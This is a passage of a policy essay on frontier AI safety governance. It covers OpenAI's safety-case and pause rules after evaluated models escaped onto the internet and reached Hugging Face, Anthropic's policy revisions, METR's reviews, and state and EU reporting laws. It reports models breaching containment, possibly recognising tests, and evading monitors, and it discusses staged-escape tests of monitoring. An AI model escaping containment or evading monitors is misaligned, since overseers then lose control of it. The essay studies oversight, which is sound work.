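The April 2025 version of the framework is still the latest known. On 28 September OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. On 18 November it published an overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use, public release and incident handling. The overview is organised by stage, from training to release, while the 2025 framework is organised by dangerous ability. Organising by stage suits the July incident better because the harm happened before any release.

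In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the promise to stop developing Critical models and applies mostly to models that outsiders use. If that reading is right, the rules with legal force cover internal testing the least.

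### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, start from the position that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main requirements:

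- The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough.
- Another staff member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply.
- Senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
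- If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new finding might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company immediately starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

The last requirement deals most directly with expiry. In late May, when a team saw models reach the open internet, the claim that the test environment contained them was no longer true. Under the new guidelines, that observation should have paused every run that depended on the claim. The pause would have happened only if the team knew that a safety case relied on the claim, so the people who operate the test environments need to read the case too.

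The dissent should help, as the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case raised doubts the company had missed. It is not entirely clear from Bu's account whether the dissenter must come from outside the training team. The dissent will be more useful if its author does not report to the person whose training run it could stop.

Because each reviewer has a veto, colleagues who want to go ahead cannot outvote one worried leader. But the reviewers all work for the company and may share its mistaken beliefs, as the chief scientist's remark about underestimating the model suggests. The guidelines therefore also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it.

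The guidelines require a safety case before a training run but not before an evaluation, which is when the models reached Hugging Face. The August monitoring rule does cover evaluations. A company that tests models for dangerous abilities should write a safety case for those tests too, because testers deliberately remove some of the usual protections.

The guidelines require OpenAI to investigate the cause of any serious incident, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

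### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extended the idea to the whole industry. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits would change as safety methods and human abilities improve. At each capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model.

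Common rules would ease the competitive pressure against pausing alone, because rivals would have to meet the same standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Yet Anthropic had reported in July that its models had reached other organisations' systems during evaluations. When each company decides for itself whether it needs to pause, similar incidents can lead to very different decisions.

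*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, notes that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of the current text, which would not yet stop any particular run, but it is too dismissive of the principle. A duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if somebody could enforce it.

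OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity can indicate that models are improving, but not whether a model has learned to evade its monitors. Developers could use it to decide when to look more closely, but they would need direct evidence about monitoring to decide whether to proceed.

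### A response checklist

A developer can prepare for the next wrong estimate by settling these points before any alarm:

1. **Who may stop work:** which people can pause a run without its owner's consent, and what would justify letting it continue.
2. **Within what time:** how long they have to decide, and what happens if nobody answers.
3. **What restarts it:** which evidence is enough, and who checks it.

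On 27 June the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation, but they let it run. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for when staff are unsure. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June activity was real, so this rule would have required a pause if the system had ranked the alert highly enough.

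Above these teams, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a model's release. The committee's chair testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain credits the committee with using this power, but says it is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The campaign also doubts that part-time board members without dedicated staff can supervise such decisions.

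David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on 3 October in which he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argued that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch and leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The June decision fits Robinson's account but does not prove it, since the staff may have misread the danger. To change incentives, OpenAI's guidelines make safety part of senior leaders' performance reviews, which could make leaders more careful but also reluctant to record an incident.

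OpenAI's whole response would now take about an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something worrying, and the teams have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if other systems fail. OpenAI designed it to stop the models if Control Room itself fails, which is the right default for a safety system.

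Speed alone would not have prevented the July incident. The automatic pause is for alerts that nobody answers, but staff answered the June alert and dismissed it. The hour also starts only when the monitors find something, so it offers no protection in an unmonitored test. Wider monitoring and the duty to prove an alarm false matter more here than the 35 seconds.

OpenAI's rules are weakest on restarting after a pause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, describes an earlier pause in staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity, restored limited access, and reported no serious problems over the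 next several weeks. The replay was a useful test of known failures, but it could not show how the monitoring would handle new ones.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* found the same weakness across the industry. Developers commit in advance to numerical thresholds for the abilities that require them to act, but they set almost none for resuming work. The main exception is a set of security levels for protecting model weights. One existing proposal would set a higher bar for resuming work than for pausing it, so that work on a model near the threshold does not repeatedly stop and restart, but it does not define adequate safeguards for each danger.

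A developer could adapt a usable restart rule from the RobotCorp plan, in which testers plant harmful changes and count how many the checks catch. It might require its monitors to catch at least 95 of 100 staged escapes that the monitoring team has not seen before, and have someone outside the training team run the test. The figure of 95 is invented, and the right one depends on how much harm a missed escape could do. The developer should choose it before a pause, because once a training run is delayed, people have a reason to lower it.

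## Loosening safeguards and rewriting thresholds

A developer whose monitors catch only 90 of 100 staged escapes can improve the monitors, or it can change the rule that demands 95. Changing the rule is sometimes right, because safeguards cost money and obstruct legitimate users, and some turn out to prevent very little harm. But three different acts all leave a company with weaker requirements, and they are hard to tell apart from outside:

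- Removal: the company drops a safeguard because evidence shows that the risk is acceptable without it.
- Redefinition: the company redraws a threshold because the old wording picked out the wrong models.
- Lowering: the company relaxes a requirement because it cannot meet it, or cannot meet it at a price it will pay.

The imagined company with the chat assistant could do any of these. If an audit shows that its filter on fermentation questions has only stopped home brewers, dropping the filter is removal. If a careful trial shows that amateurs get no real help from models scoring 65, moving the danger line up from 60 is redefinition. If the next model scores 63 and the safeguards aren't ready, moving the line to 70 is lowering, whatever reason the company records.

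Three questions help to separate them:

1. What did the company learn? Removal needs new evidence about the danger or the safeguard. Redefinition needs an example that the old wording got wrong. An approaching release date is neither.
2. Would the company make the same change if it already met the old requirement? If not, it is lowering the requirement.
3. Does the change alter the verdict on the current model or the next one? The company should assess both models under the old rule and the new rule, and publish any difference.

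Only the company can answer the second question with confidence, but an outsider with the test results can check the third. Lowering is not always wrong, but it means the company must either claim less in its safety case or admit that it is accepting more risk.

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a log of changes, so outsiders can ask these questions about real cases. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one made teams rush elicitation. It also dropped the promised sixfold figure for its buffer. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence.

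Better testing is a fair reason to redefine the interval between tests. But a longer interval calls for a larger buffer, and Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in the same revision, which looks like lowering the standard. Anthropic judged that its shortfalls posed minimal risk, which was plausible for 2024 models.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so the promise added needless complexity. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the main version history did not flag this change, although a document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that its policy still defined the next capability thresholds. However, the policy did not contain the detailed warning tests that the 2023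 version had promised.

The most disputed of the early changes came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without state backing. Under the policy, insiders counted as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not say how many employees it covered.

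In the change log, Anthropic defended the exclusion by considering how each harm would happen. For biological weapons, it worried about many people getting an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards on many questions) than through theft, which few employees would be capable of. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

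These are arguments about danger, so on paper the change was a redefinition. The arguments have a gap, because outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that does not protect against insiders may therefore also be weaker against attackers the standard still covers. The timing is also a problem, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company already met the older, stricter standard when it changed the text.

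A later account by a senior employee makes it more plausible that Anthropic lowered the standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that some staff thought the standard required protecting the weights even from technical employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time the company had. He does not say that this prompted the revision, but his account is a reason to doubt that Anthropic would have made the same change if it had already met the goal.

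Even if the exclusion was right for Opus 4, it won't remain right as models become more capable. Anthropic itself recommends protecting models that can automate top research teams against malicious employees with the highest level of access. The company should therefore have set a capability limit on the exclusion from the start.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Before Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it could not. The new version splits that commitment in two. One part lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

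The company replaced the promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in use. It promises to delay highly capable models while it clearly leads, and also if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match.

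Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them. It must report any noteworthy change to a safeguard described in an earlier Risk Report, and should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. These are good rules, but the first does not rule out lowering a goal after missing it.

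### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason is that rivals would not pause with it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that a company pausing alone today would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit. He did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pause six months later is some evidence against his view, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the company said the decision hurt its competitive position. But that pause was short and followed a security breach, so it does not show that a company would stop for months because of a threshold.

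Another reason is that thresholds turned out to be unclear. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone when it activated ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when it entered the zone might wait a long time without persuading anyone else to act.

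Karnofsky also argues that the old requirements distorted safety work. People generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models crossed the next thresholds. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could therefore pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

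Because of the same requirements, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. But safety cases use these assessments as evidence, and by his account the company badly wanted them to show that models had not crossed the thresholds.

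Removing the consequence relieves that pressure, and Karnofsky expects more honest reports as a result. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which is consistent with his prediction, though nobody can know what it would have concluded under the old policy. The pressure would also ease, without removing the consequence, if someone with no stake in the release judged whether a model had crossed the threshold.

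### Thresholds redrawn in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the "AI R&D-4" threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, in Version 3.0, the company replaced the threshold with one that had previously marked the level above.

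This change had less effect because Anthropic was already publishing sabotage reports on its strongest models, and version 3.0 added a separate threshold for sabotage. But a model that the old rule might soon have caught could now pass under the new one, and the third question is meant to reveal that difference.

The new threshold was also unclear. It applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example: if models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase in a year. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly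 sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Each choice is defensible, since Anthropic wants this threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. But on all three points it chose the meaning that models will take longer to reach. If bad drafting were the only problem, corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross. A developer could record whether each revision makes a threshold easier or harder to cross, and get an outside check when several in a row go the same way.

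The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. In February it covered weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 in the damage they could do, and since May it has covered weapons comparable to COVID-19. It is looser because the model must now be able to replace scarce experts, whereas in February the model only had to give significant help to a team such as one with expert backing. Anthropic should publish a verdict under the February wording alongside its September verdict on this threshold, so that readers can see whether the revision changed the result.

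### Assessments of the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they reacted badly to the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in a personal capacity. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The policy changed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level and could go lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead.

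In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used an exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because the exception would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. That temptation remains under version 3.0, which also lets Anthropic justify a release partly by comparison with other developers' models. However, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve a report that relies heavily on such a comparison.

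Williams and Freund worry most that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that admits high risk to alarm people much less than a pause would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They would have liked more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals.

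The sharpest criticism is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Mowshowitz makes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he thinks announcing the change is better than silently breaking the commitment later. The old policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and Anthropic added little to the risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. He is mostly right, but Anthropic still promises to delay when it clearly leads, which rules out the most obvious case.

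Oliver Habryka, of the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but wants Anthropic held accountable for breaking its promise. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now says he was describing the policy's text, and that the case for such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation.

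The old text contained exceptions and could be revised, so Anthropic can argue that it complied with its wording. Whether or not it did, a safety case that relies on a developer's promise to pause should list that promise as a validity condition. Any case that relied on Anthropic's earlier promise expired on 24 February 2026, even if the models behaved exactly as before.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports and roadmaps but worried that more flexible rules could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company justifies one small step after another. Comparing each revision only with the previous one would hide the total change, just as comparing each model only with its predecessor hides the total gain in ability.

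### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI has a written exception of its own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, the company may reduce its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
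- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, as Constantin reported.

The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards openly and under conditions, which is better than finding a technical excuse later. Its weakness is that the least careful rival determines how low they can go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of 100 attacks and a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could go down to 61 if it judged that the overall risk would barely rise, since attackers could use the rival's model anyway. If the rival then fell to 40, OpenAI's minimum would fall too. Several developers could each call the risk they added small while the total risk grew.

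The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws the system. A better version would set a date for reviewing the change and restore the earlier safeguards automatically unless OpenAI confirmed that the reason for loosening them still applied.

### Four rules for loosening

A developer that wants to remove a safeguard or relax a threshold can follow four rules:

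1. Judge the change against the next model as well as the present one. Reopening plans that suited Alpha failed against Delta, and a safeguard can be unnecessary for one model and essential for its successor.
2. Require more evidence to loosen than to tighten. One successful attack in testing can justify a new safeguard, while 300 failures in a row still leave open a success rate of 1 per cent.
3. Keep the means of reversal ready. Staff should be able to restore the safeguard within a stated time, and should practise doing so.
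4. Name the sign that reverses the change, and the person who watches for it.

Suppose a company's cyber assistant can carry out attacks that take an expert four hours, and the danger level is ten hours. Even if weak elicitation has hidden one doubling, the true figure is eight hours, still below the danger level. A filter on requests to write attack code costs the company $1 million a month in computing and lost customers. On 1 June the company concludes, correctly, that it does not need the filter for this model.

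The company's next model, due on 1 July, is twice as capable and can carry out eight-hour attacks. With the same allowance for weak elicitation, it could carry out 16-hour attacks, so the company can no longer rule out the danger. The table compares its choices on 1 June. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice on 1 June | Cost in June | Cost to restore | Position on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter on | $1 million | None | The new model can go out with the filter |
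| Remove it and reassign the team | None | $3 million and two months | The release waits until September or goes ahead unprotected |
| Switch it off but maintain it | $200,000 | None | Staff switch it on before the release |

Reassigning the team saves $1 million but later costs $3 million, not counting the delay or the danger. Switching the filter off but maintaining it saves $800,000 compared with leaving it on. The company would still have to test the filter on the new model during June, because a filter that worked with the old model may not work with a stronger one. A suitable trigger for switching it back on is any version of the new model completing a five-hour attack during training, since one undetected doubling in the length of attack it can complete would bring that to ten hours.

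To remove the filter permanently, the company would need its current model to be limited to attacks of 2.5 hours. That limit allows for one doubling with the next release and another to account for weak elicitation. Allowing for a third doubling, in case capability jumps suddenly, lowers the limit to 1.25 hours. The evidence of 1 June was accurate, but it justified removing the filter for only a month.

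### When strict rules stay too long

Rules like these make loosening slower, and Karnofsky's experience shows the harm this can do. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, to make the weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and that burdensome rules with little benefit can turn people against safety work in general.

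This is a good argument for removing safeguards that do little, which the four rules allow, and for setting targets that staff can reach. Karnofsky compares the new roadmap to a runner who runs faster by trying to beat a personal best instead of the world record. But a safety case has to state what would make the system safe, and a more realistic target for staff does not make that requirement easier to meet. If a model needs protection from state-backed thieves and the company cannot provide it, the case fails even if a reachable goal improves security.

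A company can therefore keep both a target that guides this year's work and a separate statement of what safety requires, as version 3.0 partly does. It should report the gap between them as a risk it is accepting. It should also say early when a requirement looks impossible. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse message to other developers. By that reasoning, dropping the unreachable security goals in February 2026 was better than narrowing a standard eight days before it took effect.

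Public reporting can also make safeguards harder to loosen without forbidding changes. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky saw staff who were considering changes to the filters remind one another that they would have to explain the changes in the next update. Explaining a change takes a company very little effort, and having to do so discourages changes that nobody wants to defend in public.

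## How outsiders can check that a safety case is current

Having to explain a change in public restrains a company only if readers can tell that something has changed. Outsiders can't test a model they have no access to, so they depend on what the company discloses. They need to know:

- when the company collected its evidence, which may be well before it published the argument
- which models the argument covers, including any that only staff use
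- which conditions must stay true
- what has changed since the evidence date
- how far the company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how quickly such a document goes out of date. Anthropic published it on 14 August, but it covers evidence only up to 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which came out after that cutoff. It does cover Model 2, an internal model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

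Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that this is only about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 50.3 per cent. The second comparison is more relevant to a safety case that relies on models being unable to automate research. Anthropic was also less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

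### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers evidence up to a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report appears, the latest published evidence may therefore be seven months old. If ability doubles every four months, it would double 1.75 times in that period, which is half the margin in the earlier worked example. Anthropic promises extra analyses between reports for some models.

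| What Anthropic must do | When | Who decides that the time has come |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months | Nobody, because the calendar settles it |
| Analyse a public model | When it releases one "significantly more capable" than all those it has publicly analysed | Anthropic |
| Analyse an internal model | Within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Anthropic |
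| Obtain an external review | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted | Anthropic for the capability; its chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust for the redactions |
| Obtain an external review | When the Trust requests one | The Trust |

The 30-day period for an internal model starts when the company reaches its conclusion, so a company that investigates for three months could publish four months after the model gains the ability and still comply. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that the company found out only through a review it began after OpenAI's incidents.

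A Risk Report must include any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This leaves less room for judgement, because how a company uses a model is closer to a fact that an auditor could check. However, the rule applies only to the scheduled reports.

The rule on internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. That seems reasonable if only trusted staff can use the model, but a safeguard can be missing inside a company for a long time. Anthropic introduced its biological-weapon filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The scheduled Risk Report in August did make the gap public, but this was about 15 months after it opened, and anyone who had relied on the filters covering all use had been wrong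 while it lasted.

A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company can therefore avoid a compulsory review by concluding that the model is still below the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs an outside check. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review even when one is not compulsory, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report.

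At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. Once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk arguments before the policy had any rule on external review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an argument that Anthropic also applied to future models within a stated scope. An outsider could use such a scope to check whether the old argument applies to a later model.

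The reviews have led to revisions. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. METR mainly disagreed with the report about the tests of the model's behaviour. It thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

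In May, METR (2026) found more serious faults in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had surveyed a small sample of staff about how they used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR again expected a corrected public version.

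METR said Anthropic had overlooked this possibility, which became the main issue in the August report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it did not indicate that the figure might be only 0.03 below 2.

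METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. If abilities double every four months, they would have nearly doubled before outsiders could read the review.

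When METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, it had seen only the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

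METR's greater access did not give the public much more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose this and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement against the redacted evidence.

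The published findings already support different conclusions about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

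The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, not the previous year's rate, so METR's estimate alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. An external review is optional until Anthropic itself concludes that it has, unless the Trust requests one.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's published criticism is evidence of candour. It has also worked with several companies, assessing the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google,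 Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But candour does not answer the objection about authority, because METR can neither demand access nor delay a release.

### Legal duties to update

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case that stays current. A company that signs its safety chapter must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which safety case researchers would call validity conditions.

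The company must update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include new tools, further training, more inference compute and near misses. Adding web search to the imagined chat assistant would count as a new tool. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

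The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Justification for accepting a risk materially undermined | A reasonable time, or before release if the company is releasing the change that caused it | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
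| EU code | Model is among the company's most capable on the market | At least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model | AI Office | As above |
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | The public | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the company | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
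| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can look for changes that the company failed to report, but the audit may come up to a year after the change.

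California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. That rule does not automatically cover Anthropic's reporting promises, because the company calls its policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The state can enforce the 30-day promise this way only if Anthropic has repeated it in the framework it publishes for California.

### Following one internal jump

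Suppose the company with the chat assistant now earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU code and has adopted Anthropic's reporting rules. Suppose also that it sends its latest summary to California on 15 February 2027. On 1 March its researchers start using a new internal model that is twice as capable as any the company has analysed publicly, and that it has no plans to release. On 31 March the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks.

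| Who would learn of the jump | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's researchers | By using the model | From 1 March |
| The public | The analysis the company promised to publish | By 30 April |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The next summary of risks from internal use | By 15 May |
| The EU's AI Office | A model report, if the company puts the model on the market | No fixed date |
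| New York's office | An incident report, if there is an incident | No fixed date |
| An auditor under the Illinois law | The first yearly audit, if it examines internal models | During 2028 |

The public learns after 60 days because of a voluntary promise. California's office receives a summary within 75 days, which the state's public-records law exempts from disclosure.

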